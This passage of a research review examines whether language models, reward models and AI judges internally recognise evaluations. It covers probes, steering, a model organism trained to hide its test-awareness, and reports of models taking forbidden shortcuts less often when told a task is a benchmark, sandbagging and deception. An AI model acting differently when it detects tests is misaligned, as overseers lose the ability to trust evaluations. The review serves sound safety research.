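*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* tested the objection by crossing two factors, what a prompt is for and how it looks. It used four kinds of prompt: benchmark items, ShareGPT messages, rewritten ShareGPT messages, and opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning benchmark, which look like casual conversation. It trained two logistic-regression probes on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained on benchmark items and ordinary chat messages, as in earlier work. The crossed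 probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt, so format alone no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of each kind that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Purpose and format | Source | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | Opening lines from MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
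| Deployment, casual format | ShareGPT messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | ShareGPT messages, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe sorted prompts almost entirely by format. It classified 94.5% of the rewritten user messages as evaluation, and none of the casual benchmark lines. A formal, academic tone without a benchmark template had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure rather than register. At first, it misclassified only 55% to 70% of the rewritten messages because some contained leftover answers. Removing those answers raised the share to 94% or 95%. Results were similar at the other layers.

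One reply is that these labels describe where a prompt came from, which the model has no access to. A user's question rewritten with four lettered options looks like a test, and a person might well call it one. The result therefore shows only that the standard probe can't distinguish a representation of being tested from a reaction to lettered options. The model may still have such a representation.

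The objection also matters less for graders than for claims about awareness. If a grader gives boxed answers extra credit whenever a prompt has a benchmark template, this inflates its benchmark score whether or not it represents the prompt as a test.

### Does the crossed probe solve the problem?

The study concludes that the crossed probe learned context, because it classified only 7.2% of the rewritten user messages as evaluation. That conclusion is doubtful because the study randomly split the prompts, 80% for training and 20% for testing, so every dataset in the test set also appeared in training. The probe could have succeeded by learning which dataset each prompt came from.

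A linear probe can separate four points under any assignment of two labels, unless the points lie in one plane. The activations have thousands of dimensions, so if the four datasets form compact clusters, a probe could learn to group them by purpose, but it could equally learn a meaningless grouping, such as benchmark items and casual user messages against the other two. Training a probe on that meaningless grouping would be a useful control. If it did as well as the crossed probe, the 7.2% would not be evidence that the model represents evaluation.

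The choice of datasets strengthens this worry. Both deployment sets came from ShareGPT, so the probe could have learned to recognise the topics of ShareGPT users. The study matched lengths only between the benchmark items and the ordinary ShareGPT messages, and the MuTual lines were shorter. It is also unclear why a model would treat the opening line of a casual dialogue as a test, so the probe's perfect score on such lines suggests that it recognised the MuTual dataset.

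The study also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. Such requests may look like real misuse, so a model could detect tests in general and still miss these. But this was the crossed probe's only test on datasets it was not trained on, so the study gives no evidence that the probe can recognise evaluations from new datasets. A better test would use several datasets for each combination of purpose and format, and hold out whole datasets instead of random prompts.

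*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* offers some evidence that the signal does not depend only on format. The study trained a logistic-regression probe on SAD prompts and tested it on rewrites of SAD prompts that the probe had not seen. The AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, while the share of prompts that Gemma-2-9B-Instruct classified correctly when asked fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. The probe therefore used information that survived rewording. However, the rewrites kept each prompt's meaning and therefore its topic, which might by itself distinguish SAD's test prompts from its deployment prompts. When the study decomposed a probe direction in Gemma-3-1B-Instruct into simpler features, no single feature matched it closely, and most of the features that differed strongly between the two kinds of prompt concerned formatting.

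### Recognising tests prompt by prompt

Most of these studies compare prompts from different sources, which makes dataset identity hard to rule out as an explanation. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) instead took their labels from the model's own answers. A model organism is a model trained to have a property so that researchers can study it. The team first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluation or the sign in its reasoning. The presence or absence of § in each answer shows whether the model treated the prompt as a test.

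The model produced the sign on 99.7% of prompts from MMLU, 14.8% from WildChat and 5.0% from HarmBench. When the system prompt stated that this was an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. When the system prompt stated that this was not an evaluation, the figure fell below 1% on every dataset in that comparison. The sign is therefore related to the idea of evaluation and isn't just a reaction to lettered options. Without such statements, it mostly tracked whether a prompt looked like a test question rather than whether its purpose seemed suspicious.

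Donnelly and colleagues then built ten probes on the original Qwen model and tested whether they predicted the sign in the organism within each of four datasets. Four of the probes were mean-difference directions from contrast prompts, one of them built from the same 16 pairs Heidari and colleagues used. Just before the model began reasoning, these four had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, and all four were below chance on WildChat. The direction from the 16 pairs reached 0.931 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but wording specific to that benchmark probably explains this, since whether a BBH prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The best of the ten probes was trained on reasoning traces in which the original model mentioned being tested, and its median AUROC was 0.661.

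This is a harder test than separating MASK from WildChat, since all the prompts in each comparison come from the same dataset. The result also comes from a single organism, and fine-tuning may have changed how it represents evaluation, which would make a probe built on the original model less accurate. Still, the same kind of direction that separates two datasets at more than 0.7 was close to useless for predicting which prompts within a dataset the model would treat as a test. Anyone applying such a direction to a grader would need to check it within datasets as well as between them.

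### From reading a signal to changing behaviour

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by erasing it or by steering with it. Steering adds a multiple of the probe's direction v to the activations a while the model runs, so they become a + αv. Positive and negative values of α push the model toward opposite sides of the contrast. The results differ widely.

| Study | Model and layers steered | Outcome measured | Effect |
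| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B, one layer | Accuracy under an instruction to underperform | Less than 5% of the lost accuracy recovered |
| *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* | Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one layer | Telling test transcripts from real ones | AUROC changed by at most 0.017 |
| *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* | Llama-3.1-8B, three layers | The same task, and compliance with harmful requests | AUROC fell by up to 0.123, and attack success moved by 7.5 points |
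| Heidari and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B, one layer | Statements about being tested, on a scale from 0 to 3 | Average rose by up to about 1.5, 0.7 and 0.2 |
| Donnelly and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B organism, six layers | Share of HarmBench answers with the § sign | From 5.0% to 40.8% or to 0.2%, depending on direction |

The number of layers steered explains some of the disagreement. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found only marginal effects from steering single layers, but clear effects from steering layers 4, 9 and 15 of Llama-3.1-8B together. Steering along random directions at those layers had none of these effects. The limit of 0.017 therefore applies to gentle steering at one layer in three models and doesn't show that the signal is generally unused.

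Steering a model toward "evaluation" seems to make it mention evaluation or print a sign for it fairly easily, but it is less clear that steering changes how the model does other work. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, Llama answered 58.6% of questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, and 15.6% when a prompt told it to underperform. Steering along the probe directions recovered at most about two percentage points, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered about 36. The team suggests that the model wasn't using the probed representation to underperform. That is plausible, because it was following an instruction and didn't need to work out whether it was being tested. Steering with features from a separate analysis recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered nearly 22%, so some of the recovery may have come simply from disrupting the model.

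Heidari and colleagues found that a direction can change how much a model talks about evaluation even when it predicts that talk poorly. In ordinary use, an AI judge detected no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the judge's rating never exceeded 0.19, and it was mostly no better than for random directions. Yet pushing the activations along the same direction made three of the four models they steered talk about evaluation more. The fourth, Qwen3-32B, responded erratically and sometimes produced nothing at all. Donnelly and colleagues similarly report that the direction from the 16 pairs was usually near chance at predicting the § sign, but was the most effective direction they found for changing how often the sign appeared.

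Steering and probing can give different results for the same activation direction v because they measure different things. Let m be some output of the model, such as its tendency to mention a test. Adding a small multiple α of v to the activations a changes m by about α(∇m·v), where ∇m describes how sensitive m is to each activation. A probe instead depends on how v·a and m vary together across real prompts. If prompts differ along v mainly because of their topic or length, the probe will predict m badly even if m is very sensitive to changes along v.

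A large steering effect therefore shows that a model can respond to a direction, but not that ordinary benchmark prompts move it far enough along that direction to matter. Testing this would require measuring how far benchmark and user prompts differ along v, then steering by that amount. For a grader, the outcome to measure would be the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, which none of these experiments measured.

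It is unclear whether models behave better or worse when they detect a test. In one study, steering Llama-3.1-8B toward "evaluation" made it comply with more harmful requests, and steering it toward "deployment" made it comply with fewer, contrary to the common worry that models behave better when they detect a test. In the same study, average compliance across 35 models fell by 5.8 percentage points when they were told that a situation was real, and by 4.8 points when they were told that a grader would assess the response.

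In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) changed the prompts rather than the activations. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite each of 371 role-playing scenarios in seven ways to make it more natural, and kept the version that Nguyen and colleagues' probe rated most like deployment. The probe then classified 26.4% of the prompts as deployment-like, up from 14.8%. Across six models, deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 percentage points.

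But the rewriting also changed the task. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who wants to spread rumours about a colleague, and a co-worker asks it a question. In the new version, a user competing with that colleague asks for advice on what to say. A model may well go along with the first prompt and refuse the second even if it doesn't recognise either as a test. Xiong and colleagues show that a probe can pick out rewrites that change behaviour, but they don't show that the probed signal caused the change.

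### Evidence from the newest models

The published probing studies use open-weight models because only their developers can read the activations of the strongest commercial models. Anthropic reported in the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", and that evaluation awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. The format objection applies here too, since evaluations and real usage differ in layout and topic as well as in purpose.

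Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports how often such a signal seems to affect the model's behaviour. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge rated the signs of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The transcripts all came from tests, so the percentage can't show how often the same readings would appear in real use. cheema also objects that the card barely estimates how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes the model's behaviour. In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI likewise cautions readers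 to interpret the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment from November 2026 in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task with no reading of activations. The result suggests that a current model can act on a cue that its predecessor largely ignored, though prompts in reward benchmarks seldom include such an explicit cue.

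## What reward models inherit and memorise

Turning a language model into a reward model usually changes weights throughout the network. This could weaken a benchmark signal, since much of what helps a model write is no longer needed. But a signal that depends only on the prompt cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, so the training doesn't directly strengthen or weaken it.

Heidari and colleagues found that DPO left the evaluation direction in two Olmo models almost unchanged, which is the closest evidence on whether such a direction survives reward-model training. A DPO model implies a reward, so these checkpoints are graders of a sort, but the team studied them only as chat models. The result also may not carry over to ordinary reward-model training, which, unlike DPO, replaces the original output layer and doesn't discourage the model from drifting far from its starting point. Although the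 direction stayed stable in the Olmo models, the effect of steering along it changed during training. The effect grew at each successive stage in the 7-billion-parameter model, but in the 32-billion-parameter model it was strongest before any instruction tuning.

### Values carried over from the base model

Reward models keep some traits of the language models they start from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models from RewardBench, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They gave each one a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scored every token in its vocabulary as if that token were the whole answer, and ranked the tokens by score. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

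The comparison used a word list from psychology with two categories. Agency words concern individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and communion words concern relationships ("love", "friends"). When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

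These ten models also differ in their preference data and training methods, so the comparison can't establish that the base model is the cause. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at two base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and found the same split in the probabilities they assign to the words. The split was already present in the pretrained versions, before instruction tuning.

They then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of those two models, with identical data and settings, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. When trained on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the Llama and Gemma models differed most at the start. The gap narrowed over the first four checkpoints, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. When they trained on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more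 data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 pairs seemed enough to remove most of it.

That threshold doesn't hold generally. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 pairs, though that group's method deliberately preserves the model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its biases too.

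Training treats a bias toward "freedom" or "love" differently from a signal that the prompt comes from a benchmark. The loss corrects the bias wherever it disagrees with people's choices between responses, but it doesn't correct a signal that depends only on the prompt, because that signal doesn't change which response wins. If part of the bias survives training on tens of thousands of preference pairs, a benchmark signal probably would too. This inference is least secure for the last few layers, where training may discard whatever doesn't help to separate good responses from bad ones. Christian and colleagues have released their checkpoints, so other researchers could test it by running the same probe on the base model and on each checkpoint.

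A reward model may also inherit from its base model a representation of how well an attempt is going, which is close to what a grader has to judge. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks this for the model's own current attempt. They built it from conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule, by comparing activations just before and just after an answer satisfies the rule. Activations along this direction were higher for correct code than for corrupted code, and steering toward high values made the model less likely to backtrack on maths problems. In a model trained to be aware of evaluations, the values were higher on evaluation prompts than on deployment prompts. If a reward model used such a direction for scoring, it might give higher scores on anything that looked like a test. An equal rise for two responses being compared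 would not change which one scored higher, but nobody has checked whether the rise is equal.

### What preference training adds

A reward model also learns from its preference data, and some of what it learns concerns the dataset rather than the quality of responses. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this with counterfactual memorisation. For each preference pair, they estimated how likely the reward model is to pick the chosen response when the pair was in its training data, and subtracted the same probability when it wasn't:

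memorisation = E[P(chosen wins) | pair in training] − E[P(chosen wins) | pair left out]

If a reward model has a 0.9 probability of getting a pair right when it has trained on that pair and 0.4 when it hasn't, the pair's memorisation is the difference, 0.5. The model then gets the pair right mainly because it trained on it. If the probability is 0.9 in both cases, memorisation is zero, because the model can work out the answer from other examples.

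To measure this, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on each of two datasets, each model on a different subset. Every preference pair was in 20 of the 25 subsets. They always left out all of a user's pairs together, so that a model couldn't learn a person's tastes from some pairs and apply them to the ones left out. All the models started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. One dataset, PRISM, has 57,900 pairs from people who rated responses by 21 models. The other, COMMUNITY, has 137,000 pairs in the English-language part they used, and a single Llama model wrote all its responses. On held-out pairs, the reward models were right 63% of the time on PRISM and 69% on COMMUNITY.

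In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which models had written the two responses. The reward models weren't given these models' names and could infer them only from the text. Even so, their average scores ranked the 21 models in nearly the same order as people's ratings did. When a user had rejected a response from a usually popular model, the reward models did much worse if the pair was new to them, but only moderately worse if they had trained on it. They seem to have learned to favour text that reads like a popular model's, and then memorised the training pairs that didn't fit this pattern.

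This matters more directly for benchmark scores than a prompt-only signal does, because the two responses can come from different models. In RewardBench's easiest chat subset, a reward model could do well by recognising GPT-4 Turbo's style without assessing the content. The reward model would then be relying on a stylistic cue it uses everywhere, rather than recognising the benchmark.

COMMUNITY has no differences in model identity, and the users mattered more there. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and other users in English proficiency or choice of topics. However, nearly all of the group had joined in a second wave of recruitment meant to bring in more people with less education. The team concludes that the reward models memorised this trait through the users'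 prompts and preferences.

The evidence here is weaker than for model identity. Each training subset contained four-fifths of the users on average, so it would normally have included many people from the second wave. A reward model that recognised the wave and had learned its typical preferences should have predicted the choices of members it hadn't seen. The poor results on those members are easier to explain if preferences vary unpredictably from person to person, because a model can memorise such choices but can't predict them. The result may therefore reflect noisy or unusual preferences rather than the model detecting where the data came from.

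The study's reward models applied a preference for long, compliant responses to pairs they hadn't seen, and had to memorise cases where people preferred a short answer or a refusal. They also memorised many easy pairs, in which the user clearly preferred one response. In PRISM, the training loss required a wider score difference for such pairs, which may partly explain this, but the pattern also appeared in COMMUNITY, where the loss had no such term.

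All of these are statistical associations. Verhoeven and colleagues trained a second, small model to predict memorisation from features of each pair, and it explained 39% of the variation in PRISM and 33% in COMMUNITY. A smaller version of the experiment on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave very similar results, but leading reward models are often larger still. The team also updated only about 2% of the parameters, which tends to reduce memorisation. Both datasets consist of conversations with recruited participants, so the study does not compare benchmark inputs with real traffic.

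### Reading the activations of graders

Probes work on both chat models and reward models. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze existing reward models and trained a simple classifier on their last-token activations. Their benchmark, MRMBench, tests whether the classifier can predict labels for six properties of a response: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

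Harmlessness gives the clearest result. With two possible labels, accuracy ranged from 54.5% for the weakest reward models to 90.9% for the best, compared with 80.4% for a baseline built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of the other figures are less informative. Five reward models from different developers all had exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that the classifiers were simply predicting the most common label. The baselines had also received some preference training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

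Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each to train a chat model. For every property, the probe's accuracy on the reward model had a correlation above 0.8 with the chat model's results. But they trained the reward models on different amounts of data, from 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs, and more data could have improved both measures without one causing the other.

AI judges can be probed in the same way, and their activations sometimes contain information that their verdicts don't reflect. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rate 1,600 news summaries and recorded the activations just before each rating. They passed these through a sparse autoencoder, which converts activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Probes on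 a few dozen features usually matched experts' ratings better than the judges' own scores did. For fluency, agreement with the experts (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) rose from −0.42 with Gemma's own scores to 0.56 with the probes, and from −0.11 to 0.60 for Qwen.

The judges' poor scores for fluency may partly be due to the instructions, which asked for summaries without formatting problems, when every summary in the benchmark is in lower case. The probes had the advantage of training on the experts' ratings. Summaries of the same article could also appear in both the training and test sets, so the probes may have learned to recognise particular articles or summarising systems as well as quality. Still, a judge can evidently hold information that its score doesn't reflect, and this could include signs that an input comes from a benchmark.

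Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to reward models too. *SAFER* (2025) uses them to study safety, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses them to detect cases where rewording text without changing its meaning reverses the model's preference. Neither paper looks for a signal that an input comes from a benchmark.

The software *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) can also test whether a reward model uses a direction. It adapts several interpretability methods to reward models by measuring everything against the scoring weights w. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a direction for agreement had a cosine similarity of 0.34 with w, and adding one unit of it to the activations raised the reward by about 1.0. For all six concepts tested, the effect on the reward was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine. One would expect such a constant ratio from adding the direction so close to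 the output that the rest of the network has little chance to respond, so these results provide little evidence about concepts that act in earlier layers.

Nadaf projected the activations at each layer onto w and found that the Skywork model's preference reached half its final strength about 90% of the way through the network. In chat models, the layer where probes best separate tests from deployment was typically near the middle. If reward models are similar, that signal would be available early enough to influence the preference. But w is meant for the last layer, so projecting middle layers onto it can miss a preference represented in another form. The preference may therefore develop earlier than the 90% point.

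Nadaf also compared two ways of ranking the parts of the network by importance. One adds up each part's contribution to the score along w. The other, activation patching, replaces a part's activations on the chosen response with those from the rejected response and measures how far the score moves. The two rankings didn't agree, with average correlations of −0.26 in the Skywork model and −0.03 in ArmoRM. Each average rests on only three preference pairs, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the disagreement is a good reason not to assume that a signal affects the verdict just because it aligns with w.

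### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have probed a reward model for a signal that separates benchmark inputs from real traffic, or to have removed that signal and measured the effect on accuracy. The methods and models needed to do this exist, and the design below is original to this report.

The prompts should include both benchmark questions and real user requests, with each task worded once as a test item and once as a user's request. Both wordings should contain the same information, and each combination of origin and format should draw on several datasets. Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 provides some of the material, since about 70% of its prompts come from real use. Varying origin and format separately also helps to distinguish recognising a test format from remembering test items. A reward model can't have memorised a private user request that the experimenter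 has just rewritten as a test question, so any benefit from the new wording would have to come from its format.

Each comparison should use the same two responses under both wordings. People should also label each pair under both wordings, because a user's casual request may call for a shorter or less formal answer than the test item does, and that could reverse which response is better.

The best place to read the signal is the last token of the prompt. Most reward models process text from left to right, so activations there are the same whichever response follows, and a probe can't pick up differences between the responses. Training the probe, choosing the layer and calculating the reported AUROC should each use a different dataset. Running the same procedure on the original language model would show whether reward-model training strengthened the signal, weakened it or left it unchanged.

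The experimenter would then erase the direction at every prompt token, across a range of middle layers, before the response tokens can use it. Later layers may rebuild the signal from other information, so the experimenter should train a new probe to check that it is gone.

Erasing a random direction is a necessary control but a weak one. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,096 of the activations' squared length, so erasing it barely changes them. Erasing the direction a probe finds may change them far more, and could do damage for that reason alone. A fairer control would scale the random change to the same size, or erase a direction that separates the same datasets into two arbitrary groups.

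The outcome is accuracy under both wordings. With invented numbers, a positive result might look like this:

| What the experimenter erases | Accuracy, test-like wording | Accuracy, user-like wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| A control direction of equal size | 89.7% | 83.6% |
| The benchmark signal | 86.0% | 83.5% |

Compared with the control, erasing the signal removes 3.7 points under the test-like wording and 0.1 under the user-like wording. Recognition would then account for about 3.6 points of the gap between the wordings, and the remaining 2.5 points would have other causes. If erasing the benchmark signal gave the same results as the control, the reward model would have the signal but not use it for its verdicts.

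A few thousand tasks would be enough to measure the effect of erasing the signal. If erasing it in 2,000 tasks turned 100 correct verdicts wrong and 20 wrong verdicts correct, accuracy would fall by four percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.55 points (√120 / 2,000). Erasing a known direction also takes little computing, because it needs only one ordinary scoring pass per response. By comparison, patching all 64 parts of an 8-billion-parameter reward model took Nadaf about 30 minutes per preference pair on one GPU.

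## Experiments on judges: spotting tests and reacting to context

Researchers can test AI judges without reading their activations, so they can include commercial models that outsiders can't probe. Some ask a judge whether a transcript comes from a test, which gives evidence on whether the judge can separate benchmark inputs from real traffic. Others keep the prompt and response fixed, change the context around them, and check whether the verdict changes. This gives evidence on whether information such as the source of a transcript could affect a verdict.

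### Asking whether a transcript is a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine models directly whether each one came from an evaluation. According to *EvalDetectBench*, the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model works through a task with tools.

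*EvalDetectBench* updates the method with 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. A judge reads a transcript and answers up to five closed questions about it, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a production setting. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation:

P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

Here K is the number of questions, and each v is 1 if the answer is "evaluation" and 0 if it is "deployment". Four "evaluation" answers out of five give 0.8.

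Twelve judges, released between April 2025 and March 2026, spotted tests with AUROCs from 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each closed-weight family the newest model did best, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI and 0.76 to 0.87 for Google. Four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The result is fairly relevant to graders because the test transcripts include prompts from XSTest and Do-Not-Answer, which are also used in RewardBench's safety section.

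Part of the score could come from the different mix of chats and agentic sessions in the two groups. About 76% of the test transcripts are chats, compared with 56% of the deployment ones. By this reference's calculation, a judge that called every chat a test and every agentic session real would reach an AUROC of about 0.60. Some labels are also debatable, because the deployment group includes 30 prompts from WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, and 20 that people wrote to provoke a model into bad behaviour. A judge that labels these prompts as tests loses points, though a person might well agree with it.

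*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* tested how much the ability to spot evaluations depends on format. It first asked 37 open-weight models directly whether each of 500 chat transcripts from the set by Needham and colleagues was an evaluation. The best AUROC was 0.714, and 24 models beat chance. On the four-way prompt set described earlier with the probes, which crosses purpose with format, the best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.644 to 0.491, so their earlier success seems to have come mostly from format. The crossed set is a harsh test, though, since it labels the opening lines of casual dialogues as evaluations. Nobody appears to have run the same check on the stronger judges in *EvalDetectBench*.

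### How the responding model affects the score

Judges react to the model's responses in a transcript as well as the user's prompts. *EvalDetectBench* had six models judge real coding sessions in which the same six models had done the work. Every judge rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Those sessions had an average P(eval) of 0.41, compared with 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. The identity of the responding model explained 11.25% of the variance in scores, but it should have explained none because every session was real.

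This confound can change a judge's measured ability even when the judge stays the same. Replacing Claude sessions with Gemini sessions in the deployment group moves that group's scores closer to the test scores and lowers the AUROC. The confound can also change how judges rank against each other.

The difference could come from the users, since people may bring different tasks to different models. To check, the researchers cut each conversation down to the first user message and a single reply. With the original model's reply, average scores for the six sources spanned 0.147. When the judge wrote its own reply to the same message, the span shrank to 0.096 and the order changed, so that the Claude users' tasks looked most like tests. Most of the effect therefore came from how the models write.

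Replacing the last few turns of a conversation with the judge's own text did not remove the confound. The researchers recommend using deployment transcripts from the judge's own model family. When those aren't available, they adjust the deployment scores slightly toward the average and spread of the judge's own family, which raised AUROCs by 0.03 to 0.07. Some of that gain may be artificial, because adjusting only the deployment scores can turn a tie into a correct ranking. Ties are common because, with at most five questions, a score can take only six values. The range of 0.76 to 0.89 comes from unadjusted scores.

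The confound also complicates the argument that a prompt-only signal cancels between two responses to the same prompt. If a response's style affects how much the whole exchange looks like a test, a signal the grader computes after the response can differ between the chosen and rejected responses, and a bonus for looking like a test would no longer cancel. This is an inference from the classification results, since the experiment measured no quality scores.

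### How the question affects the answer

Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. *EvalDetectBench* instead picks a set of questions for each judge. It uses a fifth of the transcripts to test all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions from a list of 20. On six judges, the fixed set gave AUROCs up to 0.08 lower than the individual sets. Testing so many combinations could overfit the sample, but AUROCs on transcripts outside the sample were still 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

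The same judge can give opposite answers to questions that seem nearly equivalent. On transcripts from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, GPT-5.4 almost always answered that the interaction came from a test. When asked about the motivation behind the same interactions, it answered 95% of the time that someone wanted to get a practical task done. Both answers are reasonable for a realistic task on a benchmark. One GDPval transcript asks for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and adds that the final message will be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 called the task practical because real work gets reviewed too.

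Judgments of realism also depend on how transcripts are presented. Menon gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 pairs of transcripts, one from a simulated safety test and one from WildChat, and asked which was more realistic. Both judges chose the simulated transcript more often when it came second, by 30 to 43 percentage points for Sonnet and 7 to 9 for Opus. When the judges rated each transcript alone from 0 to 10, no simulated transcript had a higher average than any real one. Yet in the paired comparisons, even with the order balanced, Sonnet chose the simulated transcript 28% to 45% of the time. The experiment used only ten transcripts of each kind, but it suggests that a judge may recognise a test when rating a transcript alone and miss it when comparing two.

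### Does asking create the distinction?

Nguyen and colleagues objected that the question may itself create the awareness. This applies to judges too, since a judge normally grades without being asked such a question. *EvalDetectBench* partly addresses this by reporting AUROC, which depends only on how the transcripts are ranked and so stays the same if the question raises every score by the same amount. But the question might raise scores more for ambiguous transcripts than for clear ones, which would change the ranking.

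Mentioning tests appears to affect models unevenly. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a system prompt that mentioned being tested lowered the AUROC of 21 models and raised that of 14. The changes ranged from −0.102 for Phi-4 to +0.077 for Llama-3.2-3B. A uniform increase in suspicion would not have changed any model's AUROC.

A judge might work out whether a transcript is a test only when asked, so it could reach an AUROC of 0.89 without making that distinction while it grades. *EvalDetectBench* therefore treats its scores as an upper bound on what a model would recognise unprompted, assuming the model answers honestly. The scores show that strong judges can separate many tests from real use, but not that they do so during ordinary grading.

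### Telling a judge what its verdict will cause

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges' verdicts on fixed responses change with the context. They collected 1,520 responses to prompts from HarmBench, WildGuard (a set of safety prompts and responses) and MT-Bench. A quarter of the responses were correct and safe, a quarter subtly harmful or misleading, a quarter refusals, and a quarter overtly harmful. Three judges labelled each response SAFE or UNSAFE under each of four system prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments.

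The baseline prompt told the judge only that it was a helpful AI assistant. The other three added a short passage about the model that had supposedly written the response:

- Under "Retraining", models with consistently low scores would undergo mandatory retraining.
- Under "Decommission", they would be permanently removed.
- Under "Deployment", models with consistently high safety scores would go out to millions of users.

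"Deployment" here means a reward for the evaluated model, not that the prompt came from a real user. All three passages describe an evaluation. The experiment therefore tests whether stakes affect verdicts, without comparing benchmark inputs with real traffic.

The most prominent result came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which flagged 33.1% of the subtly harmful HarmBench responses as unsafe at baseline and 23.3% under "Deployment", a fall of 9.8 percentage points. Averaged over the response types in HarmBench and WildGuard, the full results in the appendix show each judge flagging between 0.3 and 2.6 points fewer responses under each framing than at baseline. The paper's summary gives 2.2 to 3.5 points, which those results don't support. For one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, the summary figures match the averages for HarmBench alone. Gupta and colleagues had expected "Deployment" to make judges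 stricter and call the result a paradox. It is less puzzling if judges tend to favour the evaluated model, since a lenient verdict helps that model under all three framings.

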